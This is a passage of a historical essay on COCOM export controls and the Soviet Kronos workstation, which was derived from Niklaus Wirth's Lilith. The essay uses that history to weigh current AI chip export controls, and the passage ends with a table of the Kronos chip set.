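# Soviet copies of Western workstations under the COCOM embargo, and what they predict about AI chip export controls

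## The embargo, the machines and the question

From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies restricted the sale of advanced technology to the Soviet Union, China and other Communist states. They agreed on the restrictions in the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or COCOM, and computers were among the most common entries on its lists. Soviet organisations could buy some Western machines under licence. They had to smuggle or copy others, or design their own.

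In the 1980s a group of students in Novosibirsk, Siberia, built the Kronos, a 32-bit workstation modeled on the Lilith, which the Swiss computer scientist Niklaus Wirth had developed in Zurich. Workstations were single-user computers for engineers and programmers, more powerful than the personal computers of the day. The students had working machines within a few years, but almost nobody could buy one because the Kronos never reached series production, meaning regular factory output rather than prototypes and small batches.

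Both halves of that story are relevant to a current dispute. The United States now restricts China's access to AI accelerators, the chips used to train and run AI models, and to the equipment for making them. Someone could conclude from the students' success that such controls are futile, since clever people will reproduce whatever they cannot buy, or from the empty order book that the controls worked.

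Writers on COCOM are similarly divided. In *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, Marks credits export controls with a critical part in the Western victory, but doubts that they would work as well against a China so deeply tied into world trade. In *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, Galeev and Sastry judge that "for all intents and purposes, it worked", though much of their essay is about smuggling and lax enforcement. The political scientists Lind and Mastanduno are more sceptical in *Hard Then, Harder Now*. They argue that the Soviet Union acquired a great deal of Western technology but fell behind anyway, because its economy was bad at absorption (putting acquired technology to work, spreading it and improving on it). They also argue that Chinese firms are good at absorption.

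### How COCOM worked

Western officials settled COCOM's framework in November 1949, and the committee began work on 1 January 1950, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter of a 1979 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. The first members were the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. Membership then stayed at fifteen until Spain joined in 1985. Australia joined in 1989, bringing the total to seventeen, which included all of NATO except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia.

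Switzerland, the home of the Lilith, stayed outside COCOM, as did Sweden, Austria and Finland. But Washington threatened economic sanctions, and in 1951 the Swiss government accepted the informal Hotz-Linder agreement to cut its trade in strategic goods with Communist states, according to SWI (2024), the international service of Swiss public broadcasting. The CIA's *Switzerland*, an evaluation of the country's export laws, reports that the Swiss let their own high technology go to the Soviet bloc within an overall annual monetary limit. They refused to re-export controlled foreign goods if the country of origin had asked for an import certificate beforehand. A Swiss design and an American chip in the same Swiss machine could therefore fall under different rules.

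COCOM had no treaty and no power to punish anyone. Members wrote the agreed controls into their own laws and kept the proceedings secret, partly because some European governments could not have defended public membership at home. The United States disclosed the committee's existence in 1953, but COCOM never published its lists. *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey, 2023) explains that scholars had to reconstruct the lists by comparing members' national lists. Any count of banned items is therefore an estimate.

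COCOM kept three lists: munitions, atomic energy, and an industrial list for goods with both civilian and military uses, including computers. Some goods on the industrial list needed the committee's permission for every sale, some could be sold to the East in fixed quantities, and some could be sold freely if the seller's government monitored their use. By one estimate in the 1979 study, the embargo covered 86 items in November 1949, 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and 149 in March 1976.

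The embargo let some Western computing through by design. A government that wanted to sell an embargoed item could request an exception, which every other member had to approve. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. The United States, the strictest member, used its veto most often, but it also filed about half of all the requests, probably because its firms led the world in computers.

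### Which computers COCOM restricted

COCOM members graded computers by speed. According to the Wilson Center's *Computers and the Cold War*, the United States kept Britain engaged with COCOM in the 1970s by letting it sell its slower computers to the East but not its faster ones. By the 1980s, members measured speed by "processing data rate", the number of bits a machine could process in a second. The official formula was more complicated, but a processor that handles 32-bit numbers and completes a million operations a second has a rate of roughly 32 million bits per second.

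In July 1984 COCOM members agreed on a new scale, which took effect on 1 January 1985. Lachica (1985), in *Controls on Exports Of Some Computers Are Lifted by U.S*, reported that computers at the bottom of the scale, including the Apple II and the Radio Shack TRS-80, were no longer controlled. Mann (1985), in *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports*, described the higher bands.

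| Processing data rate (bits per second) | Treatment from January 1985 |
|---|---|
| Under 2 million, with memory up to 1.15 million bits (about 144 kilobytes) | No licence needed |
| 5 to 15 million | Each government decided for itself and reported its sales monthly |
| 28 to 48 million | Thirty-day review by the other members, who leaned towards approval for civilian buyers |
| 48 million and above | All fifteen members had to agree |

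The scale was less clear-cut than it looks. Pentagon officials called the 48-million mark a "red line", but Commerce Department officials told Mann that the members had explicitly rejected one. When asked whether a machine in the 5-to-15-million band could be exported freely, the department's acting assistant secretary did not give a yes or no, saying only that it depended on the model, whether it had a hard disk and how rugged it was. The new rules were also less strict for personal computers and mainframes than for software and the fast minicomputers of the day.

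The limits then rose in steps. *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products* (Lachica and Browning, 1988) reported that members agreed in January 1988 to free some less sophisticated computers from control. On 15 August 1989 the United States lifted its own controls on ordinary desktop machines with up to about five megabytes of memory. Physics Today's *Removing Controls on PCs Revives Worries on Exports* attributes this to the Commerce Department's finding that 70 vendors in 11 countries outside COCOM were selling such machines. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney protested publicly the day after the announcement.

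The larger change came in 1990. In May the White House press secretary announced an American proposal to free computers up to 275 million bits per second from export controls (Fitzwater, 1990). COCOM met in Paris on 6 and 7 June and agreed to revise its computer controls from 1 July, a minister told the British Parliament (Hansard, 1990). The trade outlet Tech Monitor reported that the new limit was 275 million, which freed most personal computers up to those with Intel's 80386 processor. Graphics workstations for high-end design work stayed restricted until the next round of changes, agreed in May 1991. Tech Monitor reported that this round would let Western firms sell minicomputers and workstations to the Soviets from September. The Soviet Union dissolved that December. COCOM members loosened the computer rules again in October 1993 and closed the committee on 31 March 1994.

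Between 1985 and 1990 the licence-free limit rose more than a hundredfold, but much of that increase only kept pace with the market. The National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991) puts the cost of a Sun workstation at about $10,000 per million instructions per second in 1985 and under $750 in 1990. When computing gets cheaper this quickly, a limit can rise steeply without narrowing the gap between the best permitted machine and the best available one.

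The embargo also failed to keep every workstation out. In 1986 a supplier to the West German car industry shipped 40 Tektronix workstations to a Belgian distributor, who moved them to Vienna on their way to the Soviet bloc. American officials broke up the scheme, but only after most of the equipment had gotten through. Forty machines could be very useful to a weapons laboratory, but they were too few to equip a country's engineers.

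### The layers of a computer

Export rules can control some aspects of a computer far more easily than others.

Published ideas are the hardest to control, because anyone can learn the principles of a processor once its inventors have described them in print. A processor's instruction set is the list of operations it can carry out, and programmers write their software to fit it. Processors with different circuits can share an instruction set, just as cars with different engines can share the same controls. A machine that behaves like a foreign original and runs its software is a functional duplicate, even if its makers designed every circuit themselves. They gain a ready-made stock of programs. Software is easy to hide and copy, as the National Academies subpanel pointed out, so one smuggled copy can serve a whole country.

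Circuit design corresponds to an engine's engineering drawings. An owner can take an engine apart and redraw it, and the subpanel counted this kind of inspection among the risks of selling a computer abroad. A board of separate chips is easier to inspect this way than the inside of a chip.

Copying a workstation also requires components, and a factory with perfect drawings can't build the machine without them, just as a car maker can't build a car without bearings from its suppliers. According to the subpanel, the Soviets admitted by 1991 that their microelectronics industry could no longer supply the parts for further functional duplicates. Better chips may have existed as laboratory samples, but evidence that they were made in industrial quantities was lacking.

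The manufacturing process is the knowledge of how to make the same part thousands of times with few rejects. In 1976 a Pentagon task force under J. Fred Bucy of the chipmaker Texas Instruments argued that controls should protect this know-how above all, because a product is only its end result. American officials took the advice. But civilian and military factories use the same know-how, so the change of emphasis made the controls broader, as Lind and Mastanduno observe, and harder to agree on with allies.

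The last category is the tools for design and manufacture. In the car plant, these are the lathes and presses, and the drafting software in the design office. For chips, they include the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon. The subpanel wanted controls on most computer products to lapse automatically, after two years for the cheapest and perhaps ten for those costing a million dollars or more. But it wanted manufacturing equipment to stay under individual licence for as long as the equipment lasted. Such equipment stays useful much longer than the computers it helps to make, and a country without it has trouble building its own industry.

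An embargo should therefore work better on tools than on ideas. The size of a machine and the number made also matter. The subpanel thought supercomputers could be controlled because they were heavy, few in number and dependent on the maker's engineers for years after delivery, but personal computers could not, because factories made them by the million. It put graphics workstations in between, since they were small enough to smuggle but not yet on sale everywhere. Even heavy tools sometimes reached the Soviet Union. In the early 1980s Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg sold it advanced milling machines that helped make its submarines quieter. Galeev and Sastry report that the suppliers kept updating the software on site for two years.

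### Copying, manufacturing and delay

People arguing about COCOM often conflate three questions: whether the target country can copy a design, whether it can manufacture the copy in volume, and how long the controls delay that production.

A working prototype is enough to show that a machine can be copied, and the Kronos project produced one. Building a prototype takes published ideas, a known instruction set, competent circuit designers, and enough components for a handful of machines, which a determined group can usually scrounge.

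Volume production, unlike a prototype, requires thousands of identical components, a stable process, the tools, and an organisation that wants to build the machine. A prototype is therefore poor evidence that any of these exist. Failure to reach volume production is also poor evidence that the embargo worked, because the cause may be domestic. Galeev and Sastry describe a domestic problem in which a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism operator and the Soviet Olympic Committee were all competing for the same IBM computer, often outbidding one another.

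The question about delay is the hardest, because nobody can observe the Soviet Union without an embargo. What historians can observe is the lag, the number of years between a product's appearance in the West and a comparable product's appearance in the embargoed country. The delay that controls cause is a difference between two lags:

delay from controls = actual lag − lag without controls

Suppose a Soviet factory began series production of a machine eight years after its Western counterpart, but would have taken only five years with free trade. The embargo would then have delayed production by three years. The eight-year gap alone does not show how much of the gap, if any, the embargo caused.

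The difference can even be negative. With free trade, Soviet customers might have bought the Western machine, and no Soviet factory would have made one. Something like this happened at the end. The National Academies subpanel reported that demand for Soviet-built personal computers "dropped precipitously" as Western ones became available. The embargo had worked rather like a protective tariff for domestic producers. It could lead to a home-built machine sooner and still leave Soviet engineers worse equipped than they would have been with imports, so an estimate of delay has to specify whether it measures the delay to Soviet producers or to the engineers who used the machines.

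Several confident verdicts on COCOM look weaker in this light. Marks observes that Russia after 1989 looked more like the America of the early 1950s than the West of its own day. That lag is striking, but he doesn't estimate how Russia would have looked without the embargo. Kline and Hwang (2021), in *From Cold War Sanctions to Weaponized Interdependence*, conclude from decades of scholarship that export controls cause delay rather than forming a permanent barrier. Delay is the right quantity to measure, though they don't estimate it in years. Lind and Mastanduno think that controls "likely mattered" but find their effect hard to separate from everything else that held the Soviet economy back.

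## How the Lilith design became the Kronos

Niklaus Wirth designed the Lilith in Zurich because he could not buy the computer he wanted. During a sabbatical in 1977 he worked at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center in California, whose staff used the Alto. Each Alto served one person and had a graphical screen, a mouse and a network connection, at a time when most programmers shared a mainframe through text terminals. Xerox built about 2,000 Altos for itself, universities and research laboratories but never sold them as a product, according to *Y Combinator's Xerox Alto* (2016), an account of restoring one. In *A Brief History of Modula and Lilith*, Wirth recalls deciding at once that there was no point in writing more software for shared mainframes.

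### The Swiss original

By early 1979, Wirth and the engineer Richard Ohran had a "barely operational" prototype of the Lilith at ETH Zurich, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology. They built its 16-bit processor by joining four AMD 2901 bit-slice chips, each of which handled four bits of a number.

Bit-slice chips also come without a fixed instruction set. The designer supplies one by writing microcode, which carries out each instruction as a short sequence of simple steps. A small team could therefore create its own instruction set without manufacturing a chip.

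Wirth used this freedom to fit the processor to a programming language, Modula-2, which he designed alongside the machine and based on his earlier language Pascal. Modula-2 lets programmers divide a large program into modules, declare what each module offers to the others, and compile them separately. According to Jacobi's *Code Generation and the Lilith Architecture* (1982), the team first defined the language, then an instruction set into which a compiler could easily translate it, and only then the hardware. Jacobi designed the instruction set with Wirth and wrote the part of the compiler that generated the instructions.

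The main benefit was compact programs, which were valuable in a machine with 128 kilobytes of memory. Wirth reports that the Lilith's code was 2.5 times as dense as code for the Motorola 68000, a leading commercial processor of the period, and 3.5 times as dense as code for Intel's 8086.

A workshop in Utah built the first series of 20 machines under Ohran's supervision and delivered them to ETH in December 1980. Wirth counts about 60 in use by 1982. *An Empirical Analysis of the Lilith Instruction Set* gives more than eighty at ETH. Some writers say 120 were sold in total, while others put several hundred in use by 1984. The figure of 120 fits ETH's numbers much better because it leaves about 40 machines for outside buyers. A total of several hundred would mean that outsiders took more than twice as many as ETH. Wirth's history describes the commercial Modula-2 compilers that other firms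 made, but does not mention large sales of the computer.

The Lilith was never a mass product either, though its makers could buy any American chip, so the Kronos would have had to outsell it to count as a commercial success. ETH retired its Liliths in 1990.

### From Zurich to a student hostel

The Lilith's design spread through publications. Wirth described the machine in an ETH technical report, *The personal computer Lilith* (1981), and at a software engineering conference in San Diego the same year. Jacobi's 1982 dissertation listed every instruction in a table and included an interpreter, a Modula-2 program that specifies exactly what each instruction does to the machine's registers and memory. The interpreter extended one that Wirth had already published. A reader with such a listing doesn't need to see a Lilith to build a processor that behaves like one.

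Western readers did much the same. In *Some Memories of Niklaus Wirth*, Odersky (2024) recalls writing a compiler with a partner for the Osborne 1, an early microcomputer with 54 kilobytes of usable memory. Halfway through, they came across two short ETH reports, one on Modula-2 and the other on the Lilith's instruction set. They switched to Modula-2 and used a variant of the Lilith's code inside their compiler because it was compact. They sold the compiler to the software firm Borland.

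In Novosibirsk, Wirth's readers were four university students: two mathematicians and two physicists. Philippova, a colleague, says in her affectionate memoir *Let me introduce* that they wanted a computer of their own instead of one shared among twelve people. They couldn't get an IBM PC or a Soviet personal computer, and whatever they built had to fit in an eight-by-ten-foot hostel room. She says they liked the idea of designing a processor around a language, but doesn't record which of Wirth's publications they had read.

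They took parts from a broken Elektronika-60, a Soviet computer that ran the same software as the American LSI-11, made by Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). They put the processor card in one postal box, the memory card in another and the disk drive in a third, and wired them together, and according to Philippova the computer worked.

Accounts of the date differ slightly. In one account, the students finished a one-board processor at the end of 1983 for the DVK, another Soviet machine with a DEC instruction set. Philippova says they started in 1984, as students. The difference in host machine matters less than it seems, because the board used DEC's Q-bus, the standard set of connections between a processor and its memory and disks. Because Soviet industry had copied DEC's machines, the students had computers they could plug their own processor into.

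The first Kronos prototype came about five years after the Lilith prototype of early 1979. More than two of those years passed before Wirth's report appeared in April 1981, and the students could hardly have started earlier because there was nothing in print to copy. Export controls did not cause that part of the lag. The students had a working board about three years after the report, built in their spare time while they were still taking their degrees.

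The project grew when Aleksandr Marchuk, who led a laboratory at the Novosibirsk Computing Center, needed a processor for a computer that would run many of them in parallel. In 1983 he first planned to redesign part of a different experimental computer around the K1804, the Soviet counterpart of AMD's bit-slice family. That plan required the engineer Mikhail Dorozhevets, but the head of Dorozhevets's laboratory refused to let him go. The students' processor was one of the few options left, so Marchuk invited the students to the institute, where they formed the Kronos Research Group.

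### One assignment, step by step

The Kronos, like the Lilith, is a stack machine, which keeps intermediate results in a pile. Instructions can push a number onto the top or pop the top one off. An addition always pops the top two numbers and pushes their sum, so the instruction doesn't need to specify where its operands are. Most processors of the period instead kept intermediate results in numbered registers, and every instruction had to specify which registers it used.

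The KRONOS Group's *The Architecture of KRONOS Family Processors* (1988), the designers' own manual, works through the Modula-2 statement `G := G + 255`, which adds 255 to a variable called G. The compiler turns it into four instructions. If G starts at 7, they run as follows, with the code bytes in hexadecimal:

| Bytes | Instruction | Effect | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | LGW2 | Push global variable number 2, which is G | 7 |
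| 10 FF | LIB FF | Push the byte that follows, 255 | 7, 255 |
| 88 | ADD | Pop two numbers and push their sum | 262 |
| 52 | SGW2 | Pop the top number and store it in variable 2 | empty |

The whole statement takes five bytes. In the first byte, 42, the digit 4 means "load a global variable" and the digit 2 is the variable's number. The processor finds G in memory by adding that number to a base address, which it keeps in a register for whichever module is running. A machine that used full 32-bit addresses would need eight bytes just for the two references to G.

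Packing a number into the instruction works only if most of the numbers are small. Jacobi measured the Lilith's load instructions and found that over 95 per cent needed an offset below 12. On the Kronos, a program can reach a module's first 14 global variables with a one-byte instruction and the rest, up to number 255, with a two-byte instruction. Rarer instructions are longer, and loading a full 32-bit constant takes five bytes.

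Reaching a variable in another module takes one more step. The instruction gives a module number and a variable number, and the processor looks up the module in a table to find where its data begin. It also finds procedures by number. Compiled programs therefore contain no fixed addresses, and the operating system can load a module into any free part of memory when a program needs it. Jacobi, who was largely responsible for this scheme, thought it one of the Lilith's most important ideas, and the Kronos group adopted it.

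### What the students kept and what they changed

The Kronos took its stack, short addresses, module table and close fit to Modula-2 from the Lilith. It also kept the Lilith's limit of 256 local variables in a procedure and its command for switching between processes, which are parts of a program that take turns to run. The largest change was the word size, which grew from 16 bits to 32.

| | Lilith | Kronos |
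|---|---|---|
| Word length | 16 bits | 32 bits |
| Bit-slice chips | AMD 2901 | Soviet 1802 and 1804 series |
| Expression stack | 16 words | 7 words |
| Program code fetched at a time | 8 bytes | 4 bytes |
| Clock rate | About 7 MHz | 3 to 4 MHz |
| Graphics hardware | Wide path to memory, fast shifter | None in the processor |
| Intended use | One user | Several users or processors |

A 16-bit address can distinguish only 65,536 memory locations. Wirth's team had already run into that limit, and Jacobi called the method for reaching a second bank of memory "a patch". The Kronos could address far more memory than anyone in Novosibirsk could install. Its boards carried between half a megabyte and two megabytes, depending on which chips the group could get.

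The Kronos also had instructions for several processors working together. The group used signals to coordinate processes. *PARK*, Kuznetsov and Tarasov's 1989 plan for a larger parallel machine, defines a signal as a queue of waiting processes with a counter. A process that sends the signal wakes the first process in the queue, or adds one to the counter if the queue is empty. A process that waits for the signal subtracts one from the counter and continues, or joins the queue if the counter is at zero. The designers' papers on the multiprocessor mention an instruction for this, but it isn't in the instruction table of the 1988 manual, so perhaps not every version had it.

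Other changes, such as the shallower stack and narrower fetch, saved components on a crowded board. The Kronos also left out the Lilith's special circuits for feeding the screen and moving blocks of pixels. The manual's instruction table still lists BBLT, the Lilith's name for the instruction that moves a block of bits, with the note "Not implemented". Kronos users did eventually get window managers and graphic editors, according to Philippova, but software or extra boards had to do the work of the missing circuits.

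The Lilith's compiler guaranteed that the stack would never overflow, and the hardware didn't check. The Kronos group added a hardware check, which they found useful for debugging their compiler.

### Which chips it used

The KRONOS Group's manual lists chips of the 1802, 1804, 155 and 531 series in the Kronos-2. The 1802 series were Soviet bit-slice chips that handled eight bits each. The 1804 series was the Soviet counterpart of the AMD family in the Lilith, and the 155 and 531 series were general-purpose logic. Some accounts name only the 1802 series, and Philippova likewise mentions an 8-bit slice, along with other standard logic chips.

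The manual is the best source, and a detail of the design supports it. To fit the first processor onto one board, the group gave it an arithmetic unit only 20 bits wide. Twenty isn't a multiple of eight, so building the unit from 8-bit slices alone would have been awkward. Two 8-bit slices and one 4-bit slice would add up to 20 bits, though no surviving parts list confirms that the group used this combination.

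All of these were Soviet chips. Philippova thought this had one advantage, that the group could build with materials at hand in any quantity, and one drawback, a low clock rate. COCOM could not have stopped the four students' prototype by blocking components, because nothing in the processor had to cross a border. The embargo may still have made the chips slower or scarcer through its effect on Soviet chip factories.

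### Whether the Kronos was a clone

Writers sometimes call the Kronos a clone of the Lilith, a claim we can check by comparing the instruction tables in Jacobi's dissertation and the Kronos manual. Each machine has 256 possible one-byte codes. Of the first 128, which mostly load and store data, 110 have the same abbreviation on both machines, but only ten of the remaining 128 do. The matches in the first half can't be a coincidence, and they show that the Kronos took more from the Lilith than "inspired by" would suggest.

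Many of the differences follow from the Kronos's wider, 32-bit word. Seven of the 18 mismatches in the first half are codes that the Lilith used for 32-bit numbers. These numbers were ordinary-sized on the Kronos, so the group could reassign the codes. The Kronos also dropped the Lilith's separate instructions for unsigned arithmetic. Wirth had needed them because a 16-bit machine couldn't spare one bit of an address for a plus or minus sign, and he later welcomed 32-bit computers as a chance to forget this complication.

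The two machines were closely related but couldn't run each other's compiled programs. For a variable in the same position, the assignment worked through above would be 42 10 FF 88 52 on the Kronos and 42 10 FF D8 52 on the Lilith. Only the byte for addition differs, but on a Kronos, D8 means "call procedure number 8", so a Lilith program would call that procedure instead of adding.

The Kronos is better described as a derivative of the Lilith than as a clone. It did not run the Lilith's software, so it inherited almost no programs. The students did not copy the circuits either, since they had different chips, a different word length and, as far as any account records, no Lilith to inspect.

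In *Kronos* (2011), their own history, the designers Kuznetsov, Nedorya and colleagues call the Kronos the first Russian 32-bit processor. That can be true only of small machines, because Soviet copies of IBM mainframes had used 32-bit words since the 1970s.

### Three models

The Kronos 2.2 was a single board that replaced the processor in a DEC-compatible Soviet computer. It was slow for a 32-bit machine, because the 20-bit arithmetic unit needed at least two clock cycles for every operation and the 16-bit bus needed two transfers to fetch each word. The KRONOS Group rated it at 600,000 stack operations a second, and a Kronos-2 at twice the performance of the Elektronika-60. It was very cheap. Philippova writes that the group passed copies to friends all over the country, and that a few ended up in Soviet army equipment.

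The Kronos 2.5, finished around 1985, was the first Kronos with a full 32-bit arithmetic unit. It took up two boards and went into a Labtam, an Australian computer that many Soviet research institutes had bought, among them the Novosibirsk Computing Center and the Institute of Cybernetics in Tallinn, Estonia. Australia was not yet in COCOM. The group replaced the Labtam's processor with its own and kept everything else. The processor was the most intricate part of the imported machine, but it was easier for the group to replace than the parts around it. Philippova says the designers preferred this model for their own work because the Labtam had a pleasant monitor and keyboard.

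The Kronos 2.6, the workstation version, used the same processor design and chips, but it had its own bus and standard European-format boards instead of relying on a host computer. Depending on the configuration, it had places for two to four people, so it wasn't always a single-user workstation.

The second board had a price. In an early specification the designers set the clock period at 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). They expected an average instruction to take one period to execute and another three-quarters of a period to fetch:

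200 ns × 1.75 = 350 ns, or about 2.86 million instructions a second

A clock can tick only as fast as the slowest signal in the processor can arrive, and signals take longer to pass between boards than to cross one. The designers had to lengthen the period to 330 nanoseconds:

330 ns × 1.75 = 578 ns, or about 1.73 million instructions a second

They reported a peak of about 1.5 million instructions a second, or two full clock periods per instruction. The slower clock therefore explains more than four-fifths of the loss, and a longer fetch than they had planned would explain the rest. The peak also depended on the host. According to the manual, the 2.5 performs only one million stack operations a second, while the 2.6 performs 1.5 million at the same clock rate. The most likely reason is that the 2.5 had to reach memory through the Labtam's bus.

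The Lilith executed between one and two million instructions a second. The Kronos 2.6 roughly matched that rate with a clock less than half as fast, and it handled numbers twice as wide. Instruction counts overstate the speed of stack machines, though, because each instruction does little. Adding 255 to a variable took four instructions. Philippova gives the 2.6 a score of about 1,600 on the Dhrystone, a standard test program of the 1980s. DEC's VAX-11/780, a refrigerator-sized minicomputer from 1977 that was the usual reference for the test, scored about 1,750. By that measure, the students' machine, built on a few circuit boards, was nearly as fast as the VAX that DEC had built roughly a decade earlier.

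### The MARS-T

Marchuk's parallel computer, the MARS-T, gave the Kronos its place in START, a three-year state programme for advanced computing. Each module of the MARS-T had a Kronos processor and its own memory. The programming model came from the British computer scientist Tony Hoare, who had proposed that parallel processes should share nothing and communicate only by passing messages, and from the transputer, a processor made by the British company Inmos that implemented his idea in hardware.

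The Novosibirsk group departed from Hoare on two main points. In Hoare's scheme, a process that sends a message waits until the other process is ready to receive it. He had considered buffering messages but rejected the idea, partly because he thought it less realistic to implement on separate processors. The MARS-T had buffers, so a sender could leave its message and carry on. Its designers thought this simpler and more efficient than making processes wait for each other, and it suited their general preference for parts that run at their own pace. They also let a running program create new processes, which could in turn create more of the same kind. Hoare had ruled that out because he wanted his scheme to work on a fixed network of processors as well as on an ordinary computer.

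The MARS-T prototypes had four Kronos 2.5 processors, half the planned eight. Each module had its own memory, and the processors also shared a memory taken from the PS-3000, another Soviet multiprocessor. The full design included a network connection and specialised processors for scientific work, but nobody built the complete machine. By August 1989 Kuznetsov and Tarasov were planning a successor that depended on a single-chip Kronos. Each of its processors would be able to reach every other processor's memory, more slowly the farther away it was.

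### Software written from nothing

Because the Kronos could run neither DEC's programs nor the Lilith's, the group wrote its own software. It wrote the operating system, Excelsior, in Modula-2 and rewrote it more than once. Unlike the Lilith's system, Excelsior served several users and ran several tasks at a time. Programs loaded modules as needed, so the disk held only one copy of each library and programmers could skip the slow step of linking everything into one large file. Philippova reports that the Modula-2 compiler, about 9,000 lines long, could compile itself in two minutes, while a compilation on an IBM PC took long enough for her to go and drink tea.

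She was fond of the machine and its makers, and her comparison isn't a benchmark, but the group clearly built a comfortable system for writing Modula-2. It was harder to use for people who wanted another language. START's teams in Moscow and Tallinn worked in C, the language of the Unix operating system, and were supposed to move their programs to the Kronos. Two projects to write a full, standard C compiler were never quite finished. Kuznetsov and Tarasov listed C and Fortran compilers among the group's achievements in 1989, but START had ended the year before, and the partner teams had gone without the C compiler they needed. The group eventually supported a version of Unix alongside Excelsior because neither side would give up its preference.

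### Where the design went next

The Kronos spread much as the Lilith had, through design documents. The group sent them to Tallinn, where engineers built the processor themselves, added one board for handling data objects and another for graphics, and completed a prototype of their own workstation in March 1988. At least four other organisations decided to make Kronos processors for their own use: the KamAZ truck factory, the Institute of Atomic Energy, an aviation research institute and ELAS, an electronics institute in Zelenograd, near Moscow.

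Each of them altered the design. ELAS changed the instruction set considerably, and the Novosibirsk group kept improving the processor and adapting it to different buses. This shows how easily competent engineers could reproduce the machine from documents. The changes also left no standard Kronos, so a program written for one might not run on another, and there was no single design to order in quantity.

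In 1989 Marchuk and two Kronos engineers travelled to Utah to meet Americans who were also designing hardware and software for Modula-2. The two groups had much in common professionally, but American government restrictions kept them from working together. The visitors were not allowed to see the Americans' chip-design software, which the Pentagon had helped to pay for.

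## Why the Kronos workstation never reached mass production

The two-board Kronos was working by about 1985, and engineers elsewhere could build one from the documents. Producing it in quantity was harder because the group's employer, the Academy of Sciences, did research, while the factories belonged to industrial ministries with their own production plans to meet. From 1985 to 1991 the group looked for a factory able and willing to make the machine.

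### START and its prototypes

The search began inside START, the state programme that had taken up the Kronos. A 1983 decree allowed researchers from different institutes to form temporary collectives for up to three years, and START was one of these. It began in 1985, involved more than 200 people in five cities and received about five million rubles a year, mainly from the State Committee for Science and Technology and the Academy. Its organisers won that money partly by presenting several projects as the Soviet answer to Japan's Fifth Generation project, a well-publicised attempt to build computers for artificial intelligence.

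The Kronos took more of START's resources than any other project. A factory in Kiev was going to produce it, and the teams in Moscow and Tallinn were going to run their software on it.

START's researchers had interesting work and the promise of a 3,000-ruble bonus, about ten months' wages, for completing it, but the factories had no such reasons to hurry. Soon after START launched, its leader, Vadim Kotov, complained that directives alone would not get an outside organisation to take part in practice. Even START's chief patron, the chairman of the State Committee, had no authority over a factory and could only try to persuade its managers and their ministry.

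START ended on schedule, on 1 April 1988, and a state commission accepted its hardware, including a family of Kronos processors. The deputy director said the work would have taken at least five years under the usual arrangements. But START had only promised prototypes. Turning one into a product required writing device drivers, editors and compilers, and the researchers did not think this was their business. "Our job is the scientific work", said Aleksandr Marchuk, who had brought the students into the institute. Kotov and his colleagues planned a permanent successor in which industrial firms would do the more routine work, but never managed to set it up.

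### The chip that the plan depended on

A factory could in principle have made the two-board processor, but it would have had to assemble each one from many small chips, and the processor would have been slow because signals were delayed between the boards. A processor on one or a few large chips would have been cheaper to assemble and faster. In October 1988 the KRONOS Group reported that it was designing a single-chip version, which it expected to run about 5 million instructions a second, more than three times the peak speed of the Kronos 2.6 workstation.

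The Kristall factory was assigned to make the chips. It belonged to the Mikroprotsessor Scientific Production Association in Kiev, which had made functional duplicates of Intel microprocessors. The Novosibirsk researchers had not chosen Kristall. Ministries offered outsiders whichever factories suited the ministries, and Kristall was probably available because better customers avoided it. It had a reputation as a second-rate chip plant, and in the early 1980s it had tried and failed to duplicate Intel's 8086 processor, for reasons that are still unclear. It was probably short of orders, so making the Kronos chips would not displace work the ministry cared about more.

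START paid Mikroprotsessor between 1 and 1.5 million rubles a year, or 20 to 30 per cent of the programme's budget. Researchers in Novosibirsk supplied the logic design, which specifies what the circuits must compute, and engineers in Kiev had to turn it into a physical layout of transistors and wires. The two groups met regularly to resolve inconsistencies and decide how to divide the processor among several chips.

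They began with a chip for the arithmetic unit and registers, planned to have 30,000 transistors and features three microns (thousandths of a millimetre) across. Intel's 8086 of 1978 had about 29,000 transistors and also used a three-micron process, so Kristall was attempting a chip about as complex as the one it had already failed to duplicate. After roughly four years, Kristall produced a version with too many errors to use.

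Soviet industry as a whole was capable of work like this. Soviet engineers developed a working duplicate of the 8086, the K1810VM86, between 1982 and 1985. The Angstrem institute in Zelenograd took five years, from 1984 to 1989, to develop the K1839, a 32-bit chip set that duplicated one of DEC's VAX computers, also at three microns, but this was a complete set that included a memory controller and an arithmetic coprocessor. By comparison, four years was not unreasonably long for a Soviet plant to spend on a difficult chip, and Kristall's failure was that it still had nothing usable by then.

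### Whether Kristall gained by not finishing

Some observers suspected that Kristall had a motive to fail, since a working chip would have ended the development contract. Its income from the Kronos, between six and eight million rubles in total, makes the suspicion plausible. Kristall received 1 to 1.5 million rubles a year under START, then roughly a million in each of 1988 and 1989 under a new contract. In 1990 it got most of the million or so that the Novosibirsk researchers had left after paying wages, and in 1991 it got a final 355,000.

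Only 10 to 15 people at Mikroprotsessor worked on the project. The contract paid a million rubles a year, or at least 67,000 per person, when a START researcher earned about 3,600. Some of the money must have gone on equipment and materials, but it was still a comfortable arrangement.

By the end of 1990 the group had tentative orders for 30 to 50 workstations at 100,000 rubles each, or 3 to 5 million rubles in total. Kristall would have received only the price of the processors, and it had already earned more from developing the chip than it could have expected from filling all of those orders.

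None of this proves that anyone at Kristall held the work back. The failure with the 8086 suggests a simpler explanation, that the plant was not good enough. Both explanations could be true. If Kristall found the chip difficult, it had little reason to put more or better engineers on it while its funding continued.

### The Kronos chips that did exist

This story seems to conflict with descriptions of a finished Kronos chip set, according to which the Kiev Research Institute of Microdevices designed and fabricated three chips.

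| Chip | Function | Circuit elements |
|---|---|---|
| KA1845VM1 | Processor with 246 instructions, running at up to 10 MHz | 199,000 |
| KA1845VS1 | Arithmetic unit, stack, shifter and registers | 16,000 |
| UUP | Memory controller with a cache and error correction | 102,000 |

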